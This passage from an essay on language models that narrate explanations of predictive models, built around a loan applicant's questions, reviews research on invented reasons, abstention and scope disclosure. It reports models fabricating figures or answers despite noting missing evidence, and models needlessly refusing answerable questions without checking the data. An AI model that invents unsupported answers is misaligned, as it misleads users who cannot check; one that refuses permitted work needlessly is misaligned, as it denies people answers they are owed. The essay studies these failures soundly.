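*DISSOLVR* (2026), which is about predicting how well chemicals dissolve, includes an experiment that raises the same difficulty. The researchers had a language model explain 30 predictions by a trained model and by a copy with random settings. The two sets of explanations agreed very little, which they take as evidence that the language model follows the numbers instead of reciting general chemistry. But the random copy had learned nothing about chemistry, so any chemical reason for its predictions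 would be false, however closely the explanation followed the numbers.

### Reasons as hypotheses

General knowledge is most useful when someone can test it. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) uses generalized additive models, which give each feature its own graph. To make a prediction, the model adds up the values read off the graphs and converts the sum into a probability. Each graph shows exactly how the model treats a feature at every value, which a SHAP table for one person does not show. The researchers gave GPT-4 the graphs one at a time, as lists of numbers, and told it to look for abnormal patterns.

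In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) discuss one of their models, which predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its predicted risk fell when creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, rose above about 5. GPT-4 pointed out that high creatinine usually means worse health, and offered two possible reasons for the drop. There might be too few such patients for the model to learn the right pattern, or doctors might treat them more aggressively. The researchers report that a clinician rated this answer as accurate and potentially useful, and they describe such answers as hypotheses that human experts have to verify.

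The pattern is certain, because it is in the graph. GPT-4 recognized from its medical knowledge that the pattern is odd, and the reasons it proposed can be checked by counting the patients with creatinine above 5 or comparing their treatment with that of other patients. GPT-4 also noticed that the data included impossible negative levels of albumin, a blood protein. In both cases, general knowledge helped to find possible faults in the model or its data, whereas a SHAPstory written to sound plausible might have hidden them.

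The narrator still has to follow the graph when it conflicts with general knowledge. Bordt and colleagues tested this by swapping the values for men and women in a model of who survived the Titanic. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now improved the chances of survival and called the result counterintuitive. The reversed SHAP tables call for the same behavior, but this is a single example, and the researchers call their evidence far from conclusive. Lengerich and colleagues asked for surprises in a pneumonia model without supplying the model. The older GPT-3.5 invented five, including a lower death rate among smokers, while GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to interpret.

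Plausible hypotheses also fail often. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) say that nobody had tested whether surprising findings from transparent models held in new patients. They ran such a test with GPT-6 Astra, which queried eight models trained on data from a large stroke trial and listed relationships that a doctor would not expect. Of 601 such relationships, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also passed a check on the training data, 33% held. An ordinary statistical scan of the data did about as well, at 30%.

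The study covers one dataset and tested whether the patterns were real, not why they occurred. A narrator that explains a pattern has to be right about both. If most of a leading model's unexpected findings do not hold up in new data, an untested explanation of one of them deserves little confidence.

### Two answers about the debt ratio

Suppose the narrator tells the applicant, "The model lowered your score because people with high debt ratios have little money to spare and are more likely to miss payments." The table supports the part about the lower score. The narrator took the rest from general knowledge, but it sounds like the model's own reason. "Because" could refer to the model's calculation, its training data or the causes of missed payments, and the table has no information about any of these.

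Now suppose it answers: "Your debt ratio lowered your score by 0.20. The explanation I have does not show why the model treats it that way. A common reason lenders give for caution is that people with high debt ratios have little money to spare." The last sentence is now a claim about lenders, which she could check against banks' published lending criteria. It remains true whatever the model has learned.

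The label therefore addresses the objection that the narrator is making things up about the model. The SHAPstories are full of words like "might" and "could", but these do not address it, because a reader would still take "might have influenced the AI model's prediction" as a guess based on evidence about the model. To work, a label has to give the source of the reason and appear next to it. If there were only a general disclaimer at the end, the reader would have to work out which sentences it covers. People may not take in even a well-placed label.

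A labeled reason can still mislead by making a faulty model look sensible. If the lender's software had recorded many debt ratios wrongly and the model had learned its penalty from those errors, the narrator would give the same answer, and the applicant would have less cause to suspect a mistake. A narrator could reduce this risk by pointing out when a contribution runs against common lending practice, as GPT-4 did with creatinine, but that would not help here because a penalty for high debt looks normal even when the data behind it are wrong.

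The value of the label also depends on who is asking. A developer at the lender can treat the common reason as a hypothesis and test it on the model and the loan records. The applicant has access to neither, so the common reason gives her background information about lending but does not answer her question about this model.

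## Refusing when the evidence is missing

The narrator could also decline to answer. When the applicant asks what would happen if she earned 10,000 more, it could say only that it cannot tell her. This avoids telling her anything false, although she learns nothing about lending in general.

### A missing answer is visible

Suppose the narrator instead answers that the raise would bring her score to 0.55. The figure is plausible and has the same format as those in her table. She cannot run the predictive model, so she can't tell that the figure is made up, and she might take a second job and reapply because of it. If the narrator refuses to answer, she has to phone the lender, but she knows that the answer is missing.

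Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, makes this case for systems that answer questions about company data. Wu led development of one at Apple for sales staff who could not read the database queries behind the figures they received. Wu argues that even if such a system is right 85% of the time, its users remain uncertain about every answer because nothing marks the wrong ones.

The argument is weaker for people who can check the answers. Wu's counterexample is an analyst who reads database code fluently and keeps asking new questions, so refusals would only slow her down. A developer at the lender, who can run the model, is in a similar position. The argument also assumes that an applicant would not notice a false answer. Wu knows of no study of how often users notice errors in the two kinds of system, and presents this part of the case as reasoning from how the systems are designed.

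### Instructing the narrator to stay within the explanation

The easiest way to get refusals is to tell the model in the prompt to answer only from the supplied explanation and to say so if the explanation does not contain the answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 100 questions that came with no source material, with and without an instruction to abstain. None of the models abstained without the instruction. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100 questions, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 38. With a hard gate, which does not depend on the model following instructions, all three abstained 98% to 100% of the time.

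This is an easy test. Every question called for a refusal, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The models also had no material that they could mistake for an answer. The applicant's narrator, by contrast, has a prompt full of relevant numbers, including a row for income, and must recognize that this row does not answer her question about income.

### Training a model to answer, ask or abstain

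*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) adds a third option, asking the user for the missing fact. For example, someone asks whether she is entitled to redundancy pay, and the system finds the right rule, which requires two years of service. If she has worked there for only fourteen months, "yes" would be wrong, so the system should first ask how long she has been employed.

Baidya describes a question by the facts that are known and the facts that are needed but missing. The incompleteness of a question q is

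I(q) = missing facts / (known facts + missing facts)

If nothing is missing, the system should answer. If something is missing that the user could supply, the system should ask for it. If no reply from the user would help, the system should abstain.

To answer the applicant's question about a raise, a narrator needs to know whether her repayments or her debt ratio would stay the same, and how the model would score the changed application. She can supply only the first fact. A narrator without tools cannot get the score, so it should abstain at once rather than delay the refusal by asking about her repayments.

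To train the system, Baidya combined four existing sets of questions about government rules, Wikipedia passages and confidentiality agreements, and converted the source texts into a graph of linked facts. Baidya then trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on 9,000 examples to reason about the graph and choose between an answer, a clarifying question and a refusal. The system uses a separate prompt to write the chosen response.

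Baidya compared this planner with three systems that used the same model without the extra training. On 900 questions, divided equally among the three actions, two of these systems chose correctly 34% of the time, about the same as random choice. One of the two had better search for relevant passages, and this raised the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 51.7%. Baidya attributes the increase to better search finding more plausible-looking evidence, which encourages the model to answer. If so, adding more background to a narrator's prompt could make invented answers more common. The third system, which used explicit rules to decide when to answer, recognized 13.3% of the questions that called for abstention, compared with 58.1% for the trained planner.

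The size of this improvement is doubtful. The planner had a different set of test questions from the other systems. Its prompts also included a list of missing facts, which the data preparation software always left empty for answerable questions. This gave the planner a hint that a real narrator would not have. According to the abstract, the planner reduced hallucinations to 33.8%, but the results table gives that figure for the rule-based system.

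The planner chose correctly for 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of questions within a longer conversation. Baidya attributes the drop to a limit on prompt length, which often cut off earlier turns. An applicant's follow-up questions always come within a conversation, so a narrator would need a higher limit.

A question about Iceland's GDP shows the other weakness. The graph's only facts about Iceland were its location and a nickname. The planner found the right country and decided to answer, and the answering program made up a figure. The applicant's table could lead to the same error, because it has a number for income but not the kind of number she needs.

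*Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to refuse unanswerable questions and say what was missing. The trained model matched or beat much larger models that had no such training, which is further evidence that training helps. Baidya makes the stronger claim that only training can produce this behavior, and that prompts and rules cannot. The experiments support this only for one small model, and larger current models do much better even without special training.

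### Keeping the language model away from the answer

Wu's design allows any component that can make things up to influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns. A language model interprets the user's message and may help word replies. Ordinary programs decide whether the question is answerable and compute the answer, so the design does not rely on the language model to recognize its own limits.

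The conversation works like this:

1. The language model records what the user has specified, such as a product, a city and a date, and leaves the rest blank.
2. If the entries conflict, the system names the conflict and asks the user to resolve it.
3. If they match a question on a list written in advance, the system restates that question in ordinary language. Once the user agrees, a fixed program turns it into a database query, and the database computes the result.
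4. If something is missing but the conversation is making progress, the system asks for it.
5. Otherwise, the system offers the nearest questions that it can answer.

Wu considers the check for conflicts especially valuable. In one example, a user asks for sales in two classes of store, but some stores belong to both classes, so adding the two totals would count those stores twice. A language model that writes its own queries would probably return a plausible number, whereas Wu's system prompts the user to choose one class. The applicant could ask something equally impossible, such as what her score would be if she earned 10,000 more while her repayments and debt ratio stayed the same. The ratio is repayments divided by income, so it would fall if her income rose and her repayments didn't change.

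Wu calls this structural abstention. Most research on abstention uses statistical methods, in which the system produces an answer and then estimates whether to trust it. Wu's system refuses whenever the request matches nothing on the list, so it needs no such estimate.

The design guarantees that no language model made up a figure and that the same confirmed question always leads to the same query, so an auditor can reconstruct how the system got any answer. When the system fails to answer a question that the data could answer, the user sees the failure. When it does return a figure, she has already read the exact question that the figure answers.

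It does not guarantee that she read that question carefully. If the person who wrote the list linked a question to the wrong query, the system will return wrong figures without warning. It also does not guarantee that the list covers what people want to know.

Wu's system ran for about two years with a list of a few thousand question templates. The team then began replacing it with a language model that looks up names and dates with tools and writes its own queries. The new system could answer more questions, and the database still did the arithmetic, but a badly chosen query could again produce a fluent wrong answer. Wu did not record how often the original system answered, asked for more information or offered other questions, so there is no measure of how often its narrow coverage kept it from answering.

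### What carries over to explanations

Baidya's system answers questions from documents and Wu's from a sales database, and neither explains a predictive model. But an explanation contains much less information than a database, and researchers have worked out which methods answer which types of question. The lender could therefore give the applicant a short list of questions the explanation can answer: how much each feature contributed, which one lowered her score most, and what change would get her approved. Her question about a raise would not match any of these, so the system would not return a score.

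About a quarter of the user questions that Liao and colleagues collected fit none of the standard types, so even a system that handled every type would have had to refuse them.

Wu's rule also prevents wrong values more reliably than unsupported reasons, because it allows a language model to word the reply once the result is known. The language model could report the debt ratio's contribution correctly and then add an unsupported reason for it. Wu's own system avoided this by filling results into fixed sentence patterns. A lender would have to do the same or check the language model's sentences for added reasons.

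And if the attribution is wrong about the predictive model, a system of this kind will report the wrong number exactly.

### Whether a language model can tell that it lacks the evidence

Instructions and training work only if the language model recognizes that something is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 20 models, using 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others depend on opinion or on recent events. Those closest to the applicant's case leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much of a drug to give it and the prescription is per kilogram.

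The researchers made some of these questions by taking math and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labeled. The definition was generous, since a response could count as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or answered only part of the question.

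The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. It hardly improved with model size. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary models they were made from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It was lower even on math and science questions, where the reasoning models gave more correct answers. These models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, or invented the missing details, before giving a definite answer. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one dataset. A system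 prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many more needless refusals.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the pattern has persisted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again finds a larger gap between answering and abstaining in reasoning models than in their ordinary versions. The reasoning models also reasoned for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

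The newest models often notice missing evidence, but they may answer anyway. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents 18 multiple-choice questions about biological data, then removed the data that supported the right answer. In one case, an agent had to name the gene that identifies a type of cell. It observed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the file, then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". Without the evidence, agents using Claude models reported in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question. In 84% of those runs, they still gave the original answer.

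Prior knowledge was part of the reason. The Claude agents could answer 83% of the questions without any data. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence on ten questions about genes, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs with the gene names shown and 93% with codes in their place. A developer could similarly hide the feature names from a narrator while it checks whether the table answers a question, then restore them in the reply. If income is labeled only "feature 2", the model cannot rely on prior knowledge about income. This may not be enough, because the codes helped less when the evidence was missing than when it was reversed.

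A simpler remedy was to add "the provided data are insufficient" to the possible answers. This more than halved the credit the Claude agents received for answers whose evidence was missing, without reducing their accuracy when the data were intact. The lack of this option had evidently caused many of the unsupported answers.

In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on satellite data and let them abstain on any question. Twelve questions concerned periods with too few clear observations, and each model tried each question three times. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra abstained in all 36 attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each abstained in 35. Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five.

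So several current models can recognize missing evidence when abstaining is an explicit option. But this result rests on only 12 questions, which a model could recognize by counting usable images. By contrast, the applicant's narrator needs some information about the method to recognize that a SHAP value for income does not determine the effect of a raise. A developer could state this limitation in the prompt.

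Recognizing missing evidence is also different from recognizing bad evidence. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues altered one satellite's readings, 53.5% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though comparison with other satellites would have revealed the change. A narrator that reliably abstains when evidence is missing may likewise base an answer on a faulty attribution.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

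Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If a model's guess has probability p of being correct, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. On a question with five options, a blind guess earns 0.2 points on average.

The same happens in training if the reward works like the test. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The model became worse at abstaining after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward verifiably correct answers. The researchers suspect that such clear-cut rewards discourage models from expressing uncertainty.

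One correction is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns

p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, only above 75%. Wu mentions TrustSQL, a test for database systems that lets users choose the penalty. Someone who would lose a lot by acting on a false answer can set it high.

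Penalties do not fully solve the problem for explanations. The narrator may be 90% sure that a higher income would raise the applicant's score, because most lenders prefer higher incomes. Even with a penalty of 3, saying so is a better strategy than refusing, although nothing in her explanation supports it. Confidence measures how likely an answer is to be true, and general knowledge can make it high even when the explanation does not support the answer.

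Under ordinary scoring, the Claude agents kept 77% of the possible credit after the evidence was removed, while an agent that declined to answer because the data were missing would have received none. Zhang and Li therefore give credit for a correct answer only if the agent also changes its answer when the evidence is removed and follows the evidence when it is reversed. By this measure, the Claude agents' score fell from 95% to 41%. A developer could test a narrator in the same way, by deleting a row of the table or reversing a sign and checking whether the answer changes.

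User ratings can also reward guessing. In the surveys by Martens and colleagues, people found stories convincing even when the narrator lacked the evidence for them. A lender that chose its narrator by customer satisfaction might well pick one that never reports that evidence is missing.

### What refusing costs

A model that abstains readily may refuse questions it could answer. *EarthRecord* included 41 questions about events such as forest loss, which the models had to answer by mapping the change from images. The three models with perfect abstention scores declined these in 46% to 67% of attempts, mostly without looking at any images. When they answered, they were right 85% to 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in all three attempts on nearly half the questions that GPT-6 Astra always declined.

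A model can abstain reliably without making many needless refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol missed only one of the 36 chances to abstain, and they declined fewer than 5% of their attempts at questions about what was on the ground. Needless refusal rates also varied widely among models from 2025. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests answers based on supplied documents, reports rates of 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer therefore has to measure both missed abstentions and needless refusals, since a test containing only unanswerable questions would favor the narrator that refuses most often.

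A similar error can occur in the loan case. If the prompt states that the predictive model is linear and gives the average income, the narrator can work out the effect of a raise, but an instruction never to answer "what if" questions would still make it refuse.

After a correct refusal, the applicant still wants to know whether the raise would help, and she may ask a general chatbot that has not seen her table. The chatbot would answer entirely from general knowledge, so she could still get a false answer even though the lender's narrator avoided giving one. She is more likely to turn to a chatbot after a bare refusal than after one that explains the limit or tells her who can answer. Tests like *AbstentionBench* do not measure this risk, because they end with the model's response.

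The lender may also owe her an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what people are entitled to know about automated credit assessments. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court found that the credit agency had broken EU data protection law by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved".

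The EU court's press release says the organization responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The release adds that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

"Could" suggests that this is one suitable way to explain a decision, not a requirement in every case. The applicant's counterfactual already does this for her debt ratio. But she is asking for the same kind of information when she asks about a raise, and a lender whose narrator declines every such question may have trouble showing that it has explained the decision. Inventing an answer would not help, because the description has to match what the lender did. The narrator may be right to refuse, but the lender should then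 have an employee answer her or run the model with her new income.

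## Telling people what the explanation covers

A refusal stops the narrator from inventing an answer, but the applicant can still infer one from the table, which shows −0.12 beside her income. She may well conclude that her income is too low and that a raise would help. If the narrator replies only that it cannot answer, she has no reason to give up this conclusion. Scope disclosure is meant to correct it by having the narrator tell her that the table does not support it, and why.

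### Readers invent answers too

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people in the UK to read explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each saw four kinds of explanation: a chart ranking the features by their importance to the model as a whole, a map of how one patient's prediction changes as two features vary, a counterfactual, and the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation.

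For each explanation, they judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, one counterfactual gave the glucose level and body mass index at which a patient's predicted risk would have been low. The statement that was impossible to infer from it was that these two features had influenced the patient's result most.

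People judged 85% of the answerable statements correctly with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On the unanswerable statements, they did best with the counterfactual, but still got only 39% right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. "Cannot infer" was the right answer four times out of eight, but people chose it fewer than two times on average. Those who did well on the answerable statements were no better at spotting the unanswerable ones. The predictive models were simple enough for every explanation to be exactly right, so faulty explanations did not cause the errors.

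With the importance chart and the model itself, people who gave a definite answer to an unanswerable statement were significantly more confident than those who recognized that they could not tell, so confidence did not help people notice their mistakes.

The title refers to a further claim, that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. The evidence for this is weaker. People recognized the limits of the map and the importance chart less often than those of counterfactuals. But neither rate differed significantly from the rate for the model itself, which people found hardest to understand.

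An independent experiment found a similar gap in a case much like the applicant's. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. A quarter received no explanation and another quarter received SHAP values. The SHAP group felt better able to change their application so that the bank would approve it, rating their ability 4.46 out of 7 on average, against 3.97 for the group with no explanation. But on two questions about which changes would help, the SHAP group scored 0.55 out of 2, hardly more than the 0.49 scored by the group with no explanation.

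One of these questions was about a loan of 1,500 euros. Asking for 3,500 would have improved the person's chances, while asking for 1,000 would not have. Common sense suggests the opposite, and a list of contributions would not correct that assumption.

Counterfactuals raised the score on these two questions to 1.05. However, when asked about features that the counterfactuals left out, people who received them scored 0.56, while people with no explanation scored 0.78. John-Mathews counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so the scores do not show how many people made up an answer. They do show that SHAP values made people feel more capable without improving their ability.

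### What nine people assumed

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning, to find out how such mistakes arise. The participants looked at three explanations, one at a time, for the credit card customer who scored 31 and wanted 50: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves. With each explanation, they tried to answer the four questions listed earlier, such as which features mattered most and what the customer could change, and they explained their reasoning after every answer.

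People generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When an explanation didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so, and instead assumed something about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that.

| Explanation | What people tried to learn from it | What they assumed | People (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | What happens if a feature rises | A contribution's sign and size show the effect of a change | 4 |
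| Attribution | What to change to reach 50 | The sign shows which way to change the feature | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | Those in the smallest change matter most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a feature helped or hurt | The direction of the suggested change shows this | 4 |
| Counterfactual | What happens if a feature rises | The effect continues in the same direction | 1 |
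| ICE curve | Which features mattered most | The size or shape of the curve shows importance | 9 |
| ICE curve | Whether a feature helped or hurt | The customer's position on the curve shows this | 6 |
| ICE curve | What happens for other people | Everyone's curve follows the same trend | 9 |

One participant noted that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". This rule works for a linear model in which higher values always help. If the loan applicant applied it to her table, she would try to increase her debt ratio, because that has the largest negative contribution.

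The researchers then put all three explanations on one dashboard. Every question now had an answer somewhere on it, but people tended to stay with the explanation they found most intuitive. One participant had ranked the features by looking at the ICE curves, then saw a similar order in the SHAP chart and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the SHAP chart and kept using the curves for everything.

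Finally, the participants questioned a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question, ran it and showed the result. It did not say that the earlier explanation was unsuitable. One participant read the SHAP values and still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another said, "I would rather use ICE to find the information".

The paper illustrates these two stages with examples but does not count how many people kept their mistaken readings. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, and defending an interpretation aloud may have made people slower to drop it. Still, the examples show how a correct answer can leave a mistake in place, since the chatbot told people which features mattered without pointing out that they had misread the curve.

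### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, after the software development term "leaky abstraction". A leaky abstraction is a simplification that lets people use something without knowing how it works, until the hidden details matter. An explanation is leaky when someone needs to know how the method works to tell whether a conclusion follows from the explanation.

Whether an explanation leaks therefore depends on the question. The applicant can see, without knowing how the SHAP calculation works, that her debt ratio lowered her score more than her income did. But to see that the −0.12 does not predict the effect of a raise, she has to know that it is an average over many comparisons with a baseline. The table does not include this fact, so she guesses what the number means.

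If this account is right, the applicant needs the hidden fact her question depends on. A clearer chart would not solve the problem, because people already read the visible part well.

The account also fits research on teaching. Science teachers sometimes use refutation texts, which state a common misconception, say it is wrong and give the correct idea. According to *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, most researchers in the field think these texts are better than ordinary explanatory texts at changing people's minds, although some studies find no difference. Xuan and colleagues based their system on this research.

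### Disclosing one limit at a time

The simplest form of disclosure is a fixed disclaimer. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a model that predicts diabetes. The disclaimer warns that the explanation covers only this patient and does not show that glucose is the most important factor for everyone.

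They doubt that such disclaimers are enough. Any explanation leaves out so much that a full list of its limits would overwhelm the reader. People would also have to understand each limit and apply it to their own question, and a long list of shortcomings might make them trust the system less. The paper proposes pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as an attribution with a counterfactual, but does not test this on users. The loan applicant already has this pair, and she still cannot tell from it what a raise would do. The interviews also suggest that people can misread explanations even when they see them side by side.

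The Explanation Navigator keeps the disclosure but limits it to the one fact that the person's question makes relevant. It handles each question in four steps:

1. A language model works out what the person wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can supply this.
3. If not, it tells the person so and names the property of the method that is responsible.
4. It picks an explanation that can answer the question, an ordinary program runs it, and the reply says why this one is suitable.

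Suppose someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature mattered most. The system replies that the curve comes from varying one feature while holding the others fixed, so it does not measure how much that feature contributed to the current score. The system then shows the SHAP values and keeps the original curve on the screen so the person can compare the two. If the first explanation can answer the question, the system skips the last two steps and answers directly.

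For the second step, the language model relies on a knowledge base that the researchers wrote. Each entry describes a method's purpose, mechanism and boundaries. The SHAP chart shows what pushed one applicant's score up or down, and by how much, by comparing the applicant with an average one. It does not apply to other applicants and "does not predict what happens if you change your factors". The boundaries also cover misreadings that came up in the interviews.

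This removes one difficulty with relying on refusals, because the language model no longer has to identify the limits of a SHAP value on its own. But someone has to write an accurate entry for every method, and any mistake in an entry reaches every user. Even the phrase "an average applicant" simplifies how SHAP works.

The language model, GPT-5.1, can still misapply the entries. In a sample of 100 questions, it chose an appropriate tool for 83. The paper does not report how often the model judged the scope correctly, so the model may sometimes have told people that an explanation lacked an answer when it had one.

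### The experiment with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues then tested the system online with 316 people. Each person saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves in one of three conditions. The first group received only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. The second could also question a restricted chatbot that disclosed the explanation's relevant limit but explained nothing further. The third used the full Explanation Navigator.

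Everyone began with two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. They then took a test on two new applicants without the chatbot, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the explanation. Every question in the test offered "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer, and this was correct for six of the ten. The table gives the share of those six that people recognized:

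| Explanation | Explanation only | With disclosure | With disclosure and a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curve | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Every increase in the table is statistically significant. The starting result for ICE curves, 16.4%, is probably worse than random guessing would have given, since most questions had three or four possible answers.

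Because "cannot tell" was right six times in ten, people could have raised their scores just by becoming more doubtful about everything. The other four questions suggest that this is not what happened. With attributions, accuracy on questions that the explanation could answer rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with disclosure and to 80.4% with the full system. With ICE curves, the full system raised it by 13.4 percentage points. People who had merely grown more doubtful would have done worse on these questions. (The paper also reports accuracy over all ten questions, but some of those figures do not match the separate ones, which are the safer guide.)

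The researchers suggest that a second explanation helps people see the limits of the first by providing a contrast. Someone who has seen a measure of importance can more easily tell that an ICE curve does not measure importance. The researchers did not test this idea. Even with the full system, people missed about a third of the out-of-scope questions for attributions and two fifths of those for ICE curves.

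Disclosure on its own also led people who used the restricted chatbot to rate the SHAP chart as less sufficiently detailed than people who had only the chart did. The rating recovered with the full system. There was no significant difference for ICE curves. The lower SHAP rating may reflect better understanding, since the chart does leave out much of what people want to know.

### How much of the gain comes from disclosure

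The comparison with the explanation alone probably overstates the effect of disclosure. Before using either chatbot, people read instructions to find out what the chart "can or cannot provide", along with suggested questions, such as whether improving the applicant's on-time payment rate would increase the score. The test included very similar questions, such as whether the score would go up or down if the number of loans increased. People without a chatbot never saw these instructions, and they finished the whole study in about 10 minutes, while the others took about 16. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice, instructions and extra time.

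The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because both groups saw the same page, asked roughly 11 or 12 questions and spent six or seven minutes chatting. The best-supported result is therefore that a disclosure works better when a suitable explanation follows it, by 16 percentage points for attributions and 26 for ICE curves.

The experiment had no group that received the suitable explanation without the disclosure. The researchers left it out because the chatbot in the interviews had given such explanations without a disclosure and had not reliably corrected people. But nine interviews cannot show how much difference the disclosure makes. Most of the effect may come from the explanation, with the disclosure adding little.

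In a classroom experiment reported in *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues (2020) tested 161 medical students on blood flow and pressure, then gave them texts with the right answers and the reasons for them. For half the students, each text also stated a common misconception and said that it was wrong. Scores rose by 22.5 percentage points with these refutations and by 22.8 without them. The refutations would have seemed very effective if the researchers had compared the texts containing them only with no text at all.

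The parallel is not exact, because the students' ordinary text contained the right answer to the question they had got wrong. In the experiment with explanations, the right answer was that the chart could not settle the question, and a second chart does not state this. Disclosure therefore has a clearer purpose here than the refutations had in the classroom, but only results from the missing group could show whether it achieves that purpose once people have the second explanation.

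The test also suited the system. It used the four types of question from the interviews and one about other applicants, and the researchers had written the knowledge base with people's mistakes on such questions in mind. This is a sensible way to build a system, but the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle questions that nobody foresaw. No test question was about why the model penalizes a feature or whether it is fair.

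People took the test straight after the practice, so it is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Studies of refutation texts disagree. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an earlier experiment in which such texts corrected teachers' misconceptions about education, but the effects disappeared within a month. The review *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* covers a study by Lithander and colleagues in which corrections of false beliefs about the brain still had an effect after a month. The duration may not matter much to the applicant, because she has a question now, but it matters more to a loan officer who reads such tables every day.

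### How often people ask out-of-scope questions

Of the questions people asked the two chatbots, 77.5% were out of scope for the explanation on the screen. People shown attributions most often asked what the applicant could change, while people shown ICE curves most often asked which features mattered most. The full system answered about two thirds of the out-of-scope questions with another explanation. The rest were mainly about terminology or the model in general.

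A lender should not expect exactly this rate. Xuan and colleagues told people to look for the chart's limits and suggested questions that would reveal them. On average, people asked roughly the required number of questions, so many of them may have been asking in order to move on. A language model also sorted the questions into those within and out of scope, and the researchers treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

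An older study recorded what people ask with less prompting. For *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, Kuźba and Biecek (2020) put a chatbot online that discussed a model of who survived the Titanic. They analyzed 621 conversations, mostly with people interested in data science. "Why" questions came up in 73 conversations and "what if" questions in 72. People asked about the data in 54 and about how to improve their chances in 24.

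Kuźba and Biecek did not measure how many questions were out of scope, and their chatbot could draw curves that answer "what if" questions. But a narrator with only an attribution could not have answered the users' questions about alternatives, data or improvement. Out-of-scope questions would therefore have been common for such a narrator, even though nobody had told these users to look for limits.

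### A disclosure for the income question

The applicant has asked what would happen if she earned 10,000 more. A narrator with only her attribution and counterfactual could reply:

> I can't work out from this explanation how earning 10,000 more would change your score. The table shows that your present income lowered your score by 0.12 compared with the average. That figure doesn't show whether earning more would help, because it sums up many comparisons between you and other people, and models that treat a raise very differently can produce the same figure. Your other explanation covers only a cut in your debt ratio to 30%. The lender has to run the model with your new income to find out, and you can ask the loans team to do this. They'll need to know whether your debt repayments would stay the same, because that affects your debt ratio.

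The third sentence makes this different from a plain refusal. It states the conclusion she has probably drawn and says that the table does not support it. It also does not imply the opposite, since the raise may well help.

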